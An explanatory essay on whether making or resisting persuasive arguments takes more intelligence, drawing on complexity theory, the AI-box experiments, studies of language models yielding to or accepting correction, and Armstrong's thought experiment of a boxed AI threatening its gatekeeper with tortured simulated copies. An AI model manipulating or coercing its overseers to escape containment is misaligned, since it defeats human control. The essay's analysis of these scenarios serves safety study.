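# Intelligence and Persuasion: Whether It Takes a Greater Mind to Make or to Resist a Persuasive Argument

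## The question and the terms it uses

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another agent believes or does by communicating with it. The persuader looks for an argument that will work, and the listener decides whether to go along with it. Intelligence plausibly helps with both tasks. It is much less clear whether intelligence helps with both equally, so that the more intelligent party wins, or whether one task is easier than the other.

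Jurors face a version of this question when they listen to an expert witness, as do car buyers when they deal with a salesperson. The question has become more pressing in artificial intelligence (AI), because people now expect to supervise systems that may come to reason better than they do. Complexity theory, economics, epistemology and psychology each address part of it.

### The AI-box experiments

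In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a well-known attempt to settle the question by experiment. People kept suggesting to him that an advanced AI would be harmless if it were kept on sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky thought this was hopeless because a system that thought "both faster and better than a human" could probably talk a human into releasing it. Others replied that they could always just say no, so he offered to play the AI himself.

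In the game, one person plays the confined AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. They talk by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not let the AI out by the end, the AI player pays a small sum: $10 in the first game, $20 in the second. Those two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards. Under it the AI player may say anything in character, true or false, but may not offer real money or make real threats. Only a voluntary release counts, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words does not. The gatekeeper has to keep talking and may not consult friends, but is otherwise free to resist by "logic, illogic, simple refusal to be convinced", or by dropping out of character altogether. (Playing for time does not help much. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player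 can announce that the week has passed.)

Yudkowsky won both of the 2002 games, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. He has since said that he played three more for much larger stakes, won the first, lost the next two, and then stopped. *AI Boxing*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed the game, mentions 26 games by Justin Corwin, who approached his own subjects and set no time limit. Corwin won many of his games but not all. After winning a game, a later player known as Tuxedage played two more against the highest bidders to find out whether he had won by skill or luck, and lost both.

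The rules of Yudkowsky's games let the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more, so nobody else knows what they said. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky explained that people who read a transcript would tell themselves the argument would not have convinced them, and that they would find it harder to reassure themselves without one. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument, to a wish to publicise the danger, or to some feature of the game that a real case would lack. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

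A single honest release in the games is enough to refute the narrow claim that no words could ever move a determined gatekeeper. Beyond this, the games prove little in either direction.

Yudkowsky's wins did not come against a random sample of people, since his stated policy was to play only with those who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine giving in. Ten dollars is also little to lose, whereas a real gatekeeper might have a great deal at stake. Both losses came in the games played for more money, but the money may not explain them, because the opponents had changed too. By his account, the later ones seemed curious about the game rather than sure that nothing could move them. Five games is also a very small sample. Even if it were random, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to about 95%.

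The losses are no more reassuring, because they show only that one human failed to persuade another in one sitting. A more capable persuader with more time might succeed. A larger problem is that all the players were human and nobody measured their abilities. The dispute is about persuasion across a capability gap, meaning a difference in measured ability between persuader and listener, and nobody can identify one in these games.

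The game also differs from the proposal behind it. The proposal was to release the AI once its makers were convinced that it was safe, so a real gatekeeper would have to tell a good case for release from a bad one. The gatekeeper in the game only has to keep saying no. These are very different tasks, and it helps to have separate words for them.

### Constructing, resisting, refuting and judging

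An argument is *sound* if it has true premises that support its conclusion. It is *compelling* to a listener who can find no fault in it, whether or not it is sound. The tasks are as follows.

- *Constructing* means finding an argument that will move a given listener to a given conclusion.
- *Resisting* means staying unmoved by an argument for a false or harmful conclusion, whether or not one can say what is wrong with it.
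- *Refuting* means identifying the false premise or the faulty step.
- *Judging* means accepting sound arguments and rejecting unsound ones.

An old classroom trick shows the difference between constructing, resisting, refuting and judging an argument. Half a page of algebra appears to prove that 1 equals 2, but one line contains a hidden division by zero. Whoever devised the trick constructed the argument. A pupil who simply goes on believing that 1 is not 2 has resisted it, and a pupil who identifies the bad line has refuted it. A teacher who marks a pile of proofs, some right and some wrong, is judging.

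Resisting arguments is trivial if that is all a listener has to do. Suppose a listener hears 100 arguments, 50 sound and 50 unsound, each for a different conclusion. Rejecting all of them takes no intelligence and keeps the listener from accepting any falsehood, but the listener also misses all 50 truths the persuaders offered.

A little notation makes the point general. Let *h* be the share of sound arguments that the listener accepts and *f* the share of unsound ones. The number of correct verdicts out of 100 is then

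50*h* + 50(1 − *f*) = 50 + 50(*h* − *f*).

The number of arguments a listener judges correctly depends only on the difference between the two shares. Any listener who treats sound and unsound arguments alike has *h* equal to *f* and gets 50 right, however stubborn or gullible he is.

| Listener | Falsehoods accepted | Truths lost | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 50 | 50 |
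| Accepts everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Accepts 40 sound and 10 unsound | 10 | 10 | 80 |

The even split is an assumption. If only 10 of the 100 arguments were sound, a listener who refused them all would miss 10 truths but judge the other 90 correctly. Refusing everything can also be sensible when accepting one false conclusion would be catastrophic, though it doesn't help a listener who wants to learn something.

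Experiments on language models, the AI systems that produce text, show how much resisting wrong claims and accepting right ones can differ in practice. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained some versions of the same models only to resist, some only to accept, and some to do both. They then had an adversary argue for false answers. The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, adopted the misinformation in about 61% of cases before this training, in 15% after training to resist, and in 23% after training to do both. On that test alone, training to resist looks best, though its results varied a lot between runs.

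The results are different on a test built much like the 100 arguments above. In half of the items the model starts with a right answer that the other speaker tries to overturn, and in the other half it starts with a wrong answer that the other speaker corrects. A model that never changed its answer would score 50%. The models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had trained only to resist persuasion rejected good corrections along with bad ones, and did poorly. Before any training, three models averaged 48.9%, about as well as if they had never changed their answers. Balanced training raised that average to 63.9%.

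Newer systems show the same split. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) challenged models with false assertions 32,270 times, just after they had answered questions about images. It measured how often they changed their answers, minus the rate at which they did so with no assertion. The result ranged from 6 to 73 percentage points across models, a much wider spread than in their accuracy on the original questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way least but was also the worst at accepting correction. xAI's Grok 4.6 held firm nearly as well and accepted correction considerably better, a difference that would not show up in a count of capitulations alone.

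For the same reason, how often a listener changes its mind is a poor measure of how well it judges. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a study of how models respond when a user disputes their answers, therefore reports a correction rate beside the persuasion rate. The correction rate is the rate at which models abandon wrong answers minus the rate at which they abandon right ones, which is *h* − *f* in another setting.

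### What "more intelligent" can mean

The word "intelligent" needs some care as well, because it can refer to at least four advantages that do not always go together.

Intelligence here most naturally means general reasoning, the ability to draw inferences, notice inconsistencies and solve unfamiliar problems on any topic. It differs from knowledge of the topic. An accountant of ordinary reasoning ability could mislead a brilliant physicist about tax law, because the physicist would not know which premises to doubt. It also differs from knowledge of the listener. A persuader may know little about a subject and reason about it badly, yet know exactly what the listener believes, wants and fears.

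Speed also matters, since a persuader who thinks a thousand times faster than the listener can try many drafts before the listener finishes reading one. Time matters for the listener as well. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) challenged small language models on multiple-choice questions without giving them new information. When a limit on reply length cut the models' reasoning short, whatever made them cave less also made them correct themselves less. When they had room to finish, the two tendencies no longer moved together. The study covers only models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger ones may behave differently. Still, it suggests that hurry alone can make a listener stubborn or pliable who could otherwise have judged the argument.

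So two agents may have no single ranking in intelligence. A persuader can think faster than the other agent but know less about the topic. AI systems, which researchers now compare with expert human persuaders, may differ from people in all four respects. The claim that "the more intelligent agent wins" is clear only once someone specifies which advantage they mean.

### The common argument and its mirror image

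Yudkowsky introduced his game with an exchange that contains an argument many people find natural. Written out in full, the argument has three premises.

1. A more intelligent agent finds more persuasive arguments.
2. To resist a bad argument, a listener must find its flaw.
3. Finding a flaw takes at least as much intelligence as hiding it.

From these it is supposed to follow that only an equal or greater mind is safe from a persuader.

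Suppose a persuader is more intelligent than a listener and wants the listener to believe something false. By premise 1, the persuader can find a better argument for the falsehood than the listener could have found, and can use the extra ability to hide the argument's flaw. By premise 3, the listener is not intelligent enough to find a flaw hidden that well. By premise 2, a listener who cannot find the flaw cannot resist the argument, so the listener ends up believing the falsehood.

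In the terms defined above, premise 1 is about constructing, premise 2 makes resisting depend on refuting, and premise 3 compares the difficulty of refuting with that of constructing. The argument needs all three premises and two assumptions that people rarely state. The first is that "intelligence" means the same thing in each premise. The second is that for any falsehood the persuader might choose, some argument would move this listener. Without such an argument, the persuader would fail however intelligent they were.

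The mirror claim is that only a greater mind can persuade a lesser one, because a more intelligent listener would see through anything a less intelligent persuader came up with. People often hold this claim together with the original one, but it does not follow from the premises above. Premise 3 makes intelligence *necessary* for finding a well-hidden flaw, whereas the mirror claim requires it to be *sufficient*, so that the more intelligent listener always finds the flaw. In its strongest form, the mirror claim also covers sound arguments, so that a lesser mind could not persuade a greater one even of something true.

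If both claims held, an agent could persuade only those less intelligent than itself, and a weaker judge could never safely rely on hearing a stronger agent's case. The following sections test the premises one by one, starting with the third because computer scientists have exact definitions of what it takes to find something and to check it.

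## Finding an argument and checking one

The third premise of the common argument was that finding a flaw takes at least as much intelligence as hiding it. Computer scientists have long compared finding a solution to a problem with checking one that someone else supplies. For many problems, checking seems to be far easier. If hearing an argument were like checking a solution, a listener could safely deal with a much more able persuader, and the third premise would be false. Whether the two are alike depends on what the listener checks.

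### Cole's factors

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of numbers of the form 2ⁿ − 1 that he took to be prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and themselves. One of these was 2⁶⁷ − 1. Mersenne had obviously not tested every number on the list, as Corry points out in *Hunting Prime Numbers*. According to PrimePages' *193707721*, an entry in an online database of primes, Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime. But his method could show only that a number had factors, not what they were.

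Frank Nelson Cole, an American mathematician, described how he found them in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903). He first looked for a factor among the first sixteen million whole numbers. Known properties of the possible factors let him discard most candidates in bulk, but none of the rest worked. (The smaller factor turned out to be above 193 million.) He then looked for two squares whose difference was 2⁶⁷ − 1, because *x*² − *y*² equals (*x* − *y*)(*x* + *y*), so such a pair would give him both factors at once. After several more rounds of sifting he had his answer:

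147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Checking this takes one long multiplication, which means adding up 9 × 12 = 108 single-digit products. The historian E. T. Bell later wrote that Cole did the sum on a blackboard without saying a word, sat down to applause, and told Bell that the search had taken him "three years of Sundays". Corry warns that Bell is not a reliable source and that nobody else seems to have recorded how long the work took. Even without Bell's story, the search was clearly harder than the check.

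Lucas's results show why it matters to have something to check. He had announced that his calculations indicated that both 2⁶⁷ − 1 and 2⁸⁹ − 1 were composite (not prime). He was right about the first and wrong about the second, but readers had no quick way to tell which claim was right without repeating the calculations. Once they had Cole's factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, they could confirm that it was composite by multiplying them.

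The gap between finding factors and checking them widens as the numbers grow. In 1997 a team led by Samuel Wagstaff split a 167-digit number into factors of 80 and 87 digits, which according to Corry took about 100,000 hours of computer time. Checking the result by multiplying the two factors by hand would take about 7,000 single-digit multiplications, which is tedious but possible.

### P, NP and NP-hard

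Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. The class P contains the problems that some method solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or its cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence that lets someone confirm the answer in a number of steps bounded in the same way. For example, the certificate for "Does 2⁶⁷ − 1 have a factor below a billion?" is 193,707,721, and a single division confirms that it is a factor.

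Every yes-or-no problem in P is also in NP, since one can check an answer by working it out afresh. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. It is *NP-complete* if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. (Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard, so Cole's number illustrates the gap between finding and checking without proving that it must exist.)

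Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe there is none, which would mean that P and NP are different, but this remains unproved. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published claimed proofs of a related conjecture about algebraic calculations. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that even a correct proof would not settle P versus NP. Individual problems can turn out to be easier than they looked. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that this problem was in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur confirmed that it was in P.

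"Easy to check" also has a technical meaning here, which is that the work grows modestly with the length of what one has to check. A long proof can therefore be easy to check and still be too much for a human reader. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof is 166 dense pages long. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed it was correct but had so far learned very little from it. A computer can check each step of a proof if someone writes it out in a formal language, and outside checkers have done this for Anthropic's November proof. The arguments people hear in court or from a salesperson rarely come in that form. They leave out steps, and many of their premises are about the world, so a listener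 cannot check them from the words alone.

### A persuader who chooses which facts to report

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, applied these ideas to persuasion directly. In his model the persuader never lies. The persuader knows a number of facts, all of them true, and decides which ones to report. The listener starts with a *prior*, the probability they give to a claim before hearing anything. They then discard every possibility that the reported facts rule out. What remains determines their *posterior*, the probability they give to the claim afterwards:

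posterior = (probability of the remaining cases in which the claim is true) / (probability of all the remaining cases).

The persuader succeeds if the posterior reaches some threshold *p*. Wojtowicz proves that deciding whether any selection of the facts will raise the posterior to *p* is NP-complete.

The problem belongs to NP because a given selection can be checked quickly, by crossing off the excluded cases, adding up what is left and comparing the result with *p*. Finding a selection by trying them all can take far longer. Each fact is either in or out, so *n* facts allow 2ⁿ selections. With 60 facts there are about 10¹⁸, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 36 years to go through them all. If P and NP differ, NP-hardness means that no method is fast in every case.

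Wojtowicz compares this to mathematical proof, where following a proof is easier than finding one. He suggests this difference helps explain why law, politics and public relations require so much skilled labour, and why people accept arguments they would not have come up with themselves.

### The flaw in the proof

To show that a problem is NP-hard, one usually takes a problem already known to be NP-hard and gives a quick recipe for turning each instance of it into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. Wojtowicz starts from *exact cover*, the problem of deciding whether, given some items and a collection of groups of those items, one can choose groups so that every item is in exactly one chosen group. His recipe makes one fact out of each group and sets *p* to 1, so the persuader has to make the listener certain.

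The two answers agree only if no two of the chosen groups overlap. But the recipe only ensures that no item belongs to *all* of them. The printed proof goes from the second condition to the first with an "i.e.", as though they were the same.

The groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} show that they are not. Together the groups cover 1, 2 and 3, and no item is in all three. But any two groups share an item, so no choice of groups covers each item exactly once, and the answer to the exact cover problem is no. The recipe still turns these groups into three facts that make the listener certain when the persuader reports all of them, so the answer to the persuasion problem is yes and the reduction fails.

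*Complexity Results of Persuasion* (Grastien, 2025) identifies the same slip and shows that it cannot be repaired when the threshold is certainty. Suppose that some selection of true facts makes the listener certain of the claim. Reporting the remaining facts can only rule out more cases, and every case left already fits the claim, so the listener stays certain. A persuader who needs certainty can therefore report everything and see whether it works, without searching for a selection. A problem this easy cannot be NP-hard unless P equals NP. For thresholds below certainty, Grastien gives a new reduction from exact cover that works, so the theorem still holds in the general case.

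Refuting an argument can also be a search whose result is quick to check, as this mistake shows. Anyone can check the three small groups in a minute, but someone had to think of them first. The mistake is in a single step of a proof less than a page long, yet it appears in both the conference paper and Wojtowicz's preprint. So premise 3 is not obviously wrong for arguments in ordinary prose.

### A version to check by hand

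A smaller example shows both why the persuader's search is hard and what the listener's check leaves out. Suppose that there are 13 tickets in a raffle. Four club members hold one ticket each. Four visitors, Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan, hold two each, and a fifth visitor, Eve, holds one. Eve has won, but only the persuader knows this. The persuader wants the listener to believe that a club member won, and the listener will act on that belief if its probability reaches 2/3. The persuader can report any of four facts, all of them true:

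1. The winner is not member 1, Ann or Bob.
2. The winner is not member 2, Cat or Dan.
3. The winner is not member 3, Bob or Cat.
4. The winner is not member 4 or Ann.

The listener's prior is 4/13, or 31%. Facts 1 and 2 together leave only member 3, member 4 and Eve, who hold one ticket each, so the posterior is exactly 2/3. None of the other 15 selections reaches 2/3.

| Facts reported | Members' tickets left | Visitors' tickets left | Belief that a member won |
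|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 4 alone | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| 1, 2 or 3 alone | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| Any other pair except 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Any other three | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| All four | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Fact 3 raises the listener's belief when the persuader reports it alone, but lowers it from 67% to 50% when the persuader has already reported facts 1 and 2. A persuader who began with fact 3, which looks as good a start as any, could never raise the belief above 50%. According to Wojtowicz, the problem is hard because each new fact changes how much all the others help, so the persuader cannot simply keep adding whichever fact helps most.

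The same construction proves the theorem in general. It starts from *set cover*, a well-known NP-complete problem. Given *n* sets of items and a limit *K* smaller than *n*, can *K* or fewer of the sets cover every item? In the corresponding raffle, *n* members have one ticket each. There is also one visitor for each item, with *W* tickets each, and a last visitor with one ticket whom no fact rules out. Fact *i* rules out member *i* and the visitors for the items in set *A*ᵢ. *W* is larger than *K*/(*n* − *K*), and the listener's threshold is (*n* − *K*)/(*n* − *K* + 1), or odds of *n* − *K* to 1.

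Suppose that the persuader reports *k* facts and that these leave *u* of the item visitors in play. The odds that a member won are then

(*n* − *k*) / (1 + *uW*).

There are three possibilities.

- If the facts rule out every item visitor and *k* is at most *K*, the odds are *n* − *k*, which is at least *n* − *K*. The persuader succeeds.
- If they rule out every item visitor but *k* is more than *K*, the odds are below *n* − *K*. The persuader has given away too many members and fails.
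- If at least one item visitor is left, the odds are at most *n*/(1 + *W*). Because *W* is larger than *K*/(*n* − *K*), 1 + *W* is larger than *n*/(*n* − *K*), so the odds are again below *n* − *K* and the persuader fails.

The persuader can therefore succeed exactly when *K* or fewer sets cover all the items, and a fast method for choosing facts would also solve set cover. In the raffle above, the sets are {Ann, Bob}, {Cat, Dan}, {Bob, Cat} and {Ann}, *K* is 2 and *W* is 2. The only pair of sets that covers all four visitors is the first and second.

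### What the listener has checked

A listener who hears facts 1 and 2 can confirm that the arithmetic is right, and might also confirm that both facts are true. But the claim is false, and the other two facts would have shown it, since all four together leave only Eve. Checking that a message moves one's belief is different from checking that its conclusion is true, and Wojtowicz's theorem shows only that the first is easy.

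The message's flaw is that it leaves out two facts. It contains no false premise or faulty step, so intelligence would not help this listener find one. A listener who had all four facts would need only the patience to cross off names, not any special ability. In this model, the persuader has a hard problem and a fully informed listener has an easy one. The listener is at risk because they have not heard all the facts, or because they do not ask why the persuader chose these ones.

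This also limits how much the theorem can explain. Wojtowicz wants to explain why people are susceptible to persuasion even when all the relevant information is public. But listeners who took all the public facts into account would reach the right belief without needing to search for a selection. His explanation needs another factor, such as people's limited time and attention. He does say that it takes time to notice patterns and rule out bad explanations, but his formal model does not include that time.

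The raffle also bears on the common argument's assumption that, for any falsehood, some argument would move the listener. If this listener had demanded 70% instead of 2/3, no selection from the four facts would have been enough, so even a persuader of unlimited intelligence would have failed if restricted to them.

### One success against all attempts

The listener's position looks worse if the persuader can keep trying than if there is only one argument to check. The persuader needs only one argument that works, whereas a listener who wants to be safe in general has to withstand every argument the persuader might find. In the AI-box game, releasing the AI once ended the game, whatever arguments the gatekeeper had resisted before.

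Suppose a listener falls for only 1% of bad arguments, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%. To keep the risk from 100 attempts to 5%, the listener could fall for no more than about one bad argument in 2,000.

Real attempts are not independent. A listener who has caught a persuader in one trick may distrust the next, or may get tired. But a persuader who can predict the listener's reactions can test selections in private, as in the raffle, and present only the one that works.

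Safety in general is also harder to establish than success. To show that the raffle listener can be misled, one only needs to name facts 1 and 2. To show that a listener who demands 70% cannot be misled, one has to rule out all 16 selections, and nobody knows a general way to prove such a guarantee with a short certificate. NP promises quick checks only for "yes, some argument works". The listener's guarantee is a "no, none does". (Later sections come to interactive proofs, in which a weak checker gains a great deal by questioning a stronger party.)

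Listeners can face a hard search too. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) considers a listener who decides in advance what evidence will persuade them, and wants the rule that most often leads to the right decision. Earlier work had shown that finding the best rule is NP-hard. The paper shows that it is hard even to guarantee a result within a factor of less than two of the best. A factor of two is trivial to achieve, because either always agreeing or always refusing is right at least half the time. So in the worst case, a listener with limited computing power may be unable to find a rule guaranteed to do much better than the better of those two.

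### Brandolini's remark

According to a popular remark, the persuader has the advantage even with a single claim. In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini tweeted that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. This became known as Brandolini's law, though it is an observation, not a measurement. *Slopaganda* (2025), a paper on propaganda and generative AI, calls the tweet facetious but takes its point seriously. *Brandolini's Law*, an Effectiviology newsletter article, notes that the law is sometimes wrong and prefers the weaker claim that nonsense *often* takes more energy to refute than to create.

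It is easy to find examples of claims that took much longer to check than to make. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, said he took three days to check a video about COVID-19 that its maker had produced in 15 minutes. That ratio is far above ten, but people rarely report the cases where they dismissed nonsense in a few seconds.

Brandolini's remark is consistent with checking being easier than finding, because the producer of nonsense has a much easier task than Cole did. Cole had to find numbers that would pass a strict test. Someone who makes a claim without caring whether it is true only has to make it plausible to listeners, and whoever wants to refute it has to work out the truth. The number 2⁶⁷ − 1 illustrates both cases. Mersenne could put it on his list of primes in a moment, and more than two centuries passed before Lucas showed that it was not prime. Cole's claim about the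 same number came with its factors, so anyone who doubted it could check by multiplying them by hand.

This suggests that listeners should ask for the workings behind a claim. How easy a claim is to check depends less on how clever its author was than on whether the author supplied something to check. A listener who puts the burden of proof on the persuader does not have to refute every unsupported claim, but will miss some truths that the persuader could not easily prove.

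### The limits of worst-case results

Wojtowicz's theorem does not show that persuasion is usually difficult. If P and NP differ, no method can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, but most of the instances that come up in practice may still be easy.

Wojtowicz himself gives an example in which each fact is a measurement from a bell-shaped distribution and the persuader wants the listener to think that the average is high. Because no fact changes the meaning of any other, the persuader can sort the measurements and report the largest ones, without searching through combinations of facts. Much everyday cherry-picking is probably closer to this than to set cover.

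The difficulty of finding the best way to persuade also depends on the details of the model. Dughmi and Xu's *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) deals with a persuader who commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and a listener who knows the rule and then picks an action. Finding the best rule is manageable if the payoffs of the different actions all have the same probability distribution. If the distributions differ, even computing how well the best rule would do is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

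The difficulty also depends on how many facts there are and how close to the best selection the persuader needs to get. A lawyer with 20 facts has about a million possible selections, which a computer can check quickly if it has a good model of the jury. Good methods can often solve even large instances of NP-hard problems, and mathematicians have found the provably shortest walking tour of 49,687 British pubs. A persuader may also settle for a selection that is nearly the best, and the theorem does not rule out finding one quickly.

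The model also makes the listener's task too easy. It lists every possible case explicitly, so the listener can update on a message by crossing off cases and adding up the rest. Thirty yes-or-no questions about the world produce about a billion combinations of answers, and working out what a new fact implies for all of them can be hard in itself. A listener facing that many cases may not even be able to check how far a message should move them.

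How much greater intelligence helps a persuader depends on the kind of advantage it gives. Speed helps little against an exponential search, because each additional fact doubles the number of selections to try. A persuader who thinks a thousand times faster than a rival can try every selection from a pool only about ten facts larger in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A persuader with a better sense of which selections are worth trying may gain much more, but worst-case theorems cannot show how much.

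## Whether a short, simple argument can be powerful

A "simple" argument can be short to state, easy to follow or easy to find, and it can have one of these properties without the others. A chess master can say in a few words that a position is lost, though a beginner might need an hour to see why. Cole's factors were short to state and easy to check but hard to find. A short argument that could talk a careful person into something drastic might also be hard to find, so the fact that nobody has thought of one yet doesn't show that none exists.

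### How many short messages there are

Fifty words of English take up about 300 characters, counting spaces. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character of ordinary English carries only about one bit of information, because the preceding text makes it easy to guess. That gives roughly 2³⁰⁰ possible 50-word messages, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

People have tried hardly any of the possible short arguments. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived, and that each spoke 16,000 words a day for 50 years. They would have produced about 6 × 10¹⁷ messages of 50 words, even if nobody ever repeated anyone else. People's failure to find a powerful short argument so far is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

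The count does not show that such an argument exists, or that it would be hard to find if it did. Nearly all of the 2³⁰⁰ messages are irrelevant, and nobody writes by picking messages at random. The difficulty of the search depends on how many of the relevant messages would work and how well the persuader knows where to look.

Fifty words also leave little room for evidence, so a short argument has to rely mostly on what the listener already believes or on how the listener reacts.

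### Russell's letter to Frege

Gottlob Frege, a German logician, spent much of his career trying to derive arithmetic from pure logic. He published the first volume of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (Basic Laws of Arithmetic) in 1893, and the second was in press when he received a letter from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, dated 16 June. Russell (1902) praised the work warmly and mentioned a single difficulty, which he stated in three sentences (27 words in English translation).

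Some predicates apply to themselves. "Is a predicate" is itself a predicate, but "is a horse" is not a horse. Let *w* be the predicate "does not apply to itself". If *w* applies to itself, then by definition it does not. If *w* does not apply to itself, then it fits its own definition, so it does. Russell added that the same problem arises for the class of all classes that are not members of themselves.

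Frege's axioms allowed him to define that class, so they led to a contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that 1 equals 2. Frege saw the problem at once. Within a week he replied that Russell's wording about predicates was inexact and gave a version that fitted his own system. He then added an appendix to the second volume, in which he wrote of having "one of the foundations of his edifice shaken after the work is finished".

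The argument in Russell's letter was much easier to follow than to discover. Frege had not noticed the contradiction in the nine years since the first volume was published. According to the Logic Museum, a website on the history of logic, Russell found it while studying Georg Cantor's proof that there is no greatest infinite number, not by reading Frege. At first he did not believe the proof, though it was sound, because he thought the class of all classes must have the greatest number there is. Thinking this through led him to the contradiction.

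Russell's argument was also much harder to answer than to state. Frege hurriedly proposed a repair that October. He gave up his assumption that two concepts have the same extension (the class of things that fall under them) only if exactly the same things fall under both. *Russell to Frege, 24 May 1903*, an article on their correspondence, recounts that Russell thought the idea behind the repair "probably correct" but found it difficult to accept. Logicians later showed that the repaired system was still contradictory if it contained at least two objects.

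The letter is a counterexample to the strongest form of the mirror claim, that a lesser mind could not persuade a greater one even of something true. It does not matter whether Russell or Frege was more intelligent, since anyone could have copied out the 27 words and posted them. Frege would still have had to accept them, because he could check every step and had already committed himself to the premises. His ability made him easier to persuade, since a reader who knew less logic might have taken the contradiction for a play on words.

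### Armstrong's threat

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, published *The AI in a Box Boxes You*, a thought experiment about the AI-box game. An AI has failed to talk its gatekeeper, Dave, into releasing it. As he gets up to leave, it makes one last attempt in 79 words. It says that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It will put the copies in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, give them the same experiences he has had since, and torture them only if they too refuse to let it out. The AI then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

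The question at the end makes the threat personal, because until then Dave might think that only other people are in danger. A copy would have Dave's memories and see the same room, so he cannot tell from memory or observation whether he is the original or a copy. One reader objected that the AI has not made any copies yet, because it is still waiting for an answer. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, retells the story with the AI announcing that it made the copies five minutes ago, which avoids this objection.

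Philosophers had already taken a similar threat seriously. In Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from people who never lie. They have made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and they will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and should therefore surrender.

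Elga's argument uses a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al, and they also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. When Al wakes up, there are four possibilities. The coin landed heads or tails, and he is either Al or the duplicate. Write HA for the probability that it landed heads and he is Al, TD for the probability that it landed tails and he is the duplicate, and so on. The coin had no effect on the duplication, so learning that he is Al should leave the probability of heads at 10%:

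HA / (HA + TA) = 0.1.

Elga's controversial step is that the probability of heads should also stay at 10% if the man learns that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate:

HA / (HA + TD) = 0.1.

Together, the two equations imply that TA equals TD. Tails has a probability of 90%, so each must be 45%. HA is then 5%, which leaves 5% for HD, so the man should give a probability of one half to being Al.

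Elga defends the controversial step by imagining that the coin decides who wakes up. Al wakes if it lands heads, and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes remembers being Al. If he trusted that memory, he would be sure that the coin had landed heads, although he has learned nothing about the toss and heads had only a 10% chance. Critics have replied that this step assumes the equal division it is supposed to prove. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that such principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk, treating unknown chances as though they were known and equal. He adds that they tend to give incoherent results in some paradoxical cases.

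Armstrong's gatekeeper, Dave, is in a better position than Dr. Evil because he has no guarantee that the AI is telling the truth. Elga's principle divides probability equally only among people who exist in the same possible world. If Dave gives a probability of 1% to the claim that the copies exist, the principle divides that 1% among him and the copies, so his chance of being a copy stays below 1% whether there are a thousand copies or a billion. The threat is still hard to dismiss, partly because even a small chance of a thousand years of torture is frightening.

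Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by making hundreds of copies of himself in advance and arranging for someone to torture any that surrendered. The other side could then make thousands, and so on. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested a kinder version, in which Dave resolves to have a friendly AI later create a vast number of copies of him and reward those that refused to release the boxed AI. So the same reasoning can support either releasing the AI or keeping it in the box, depending on who promises more copies.

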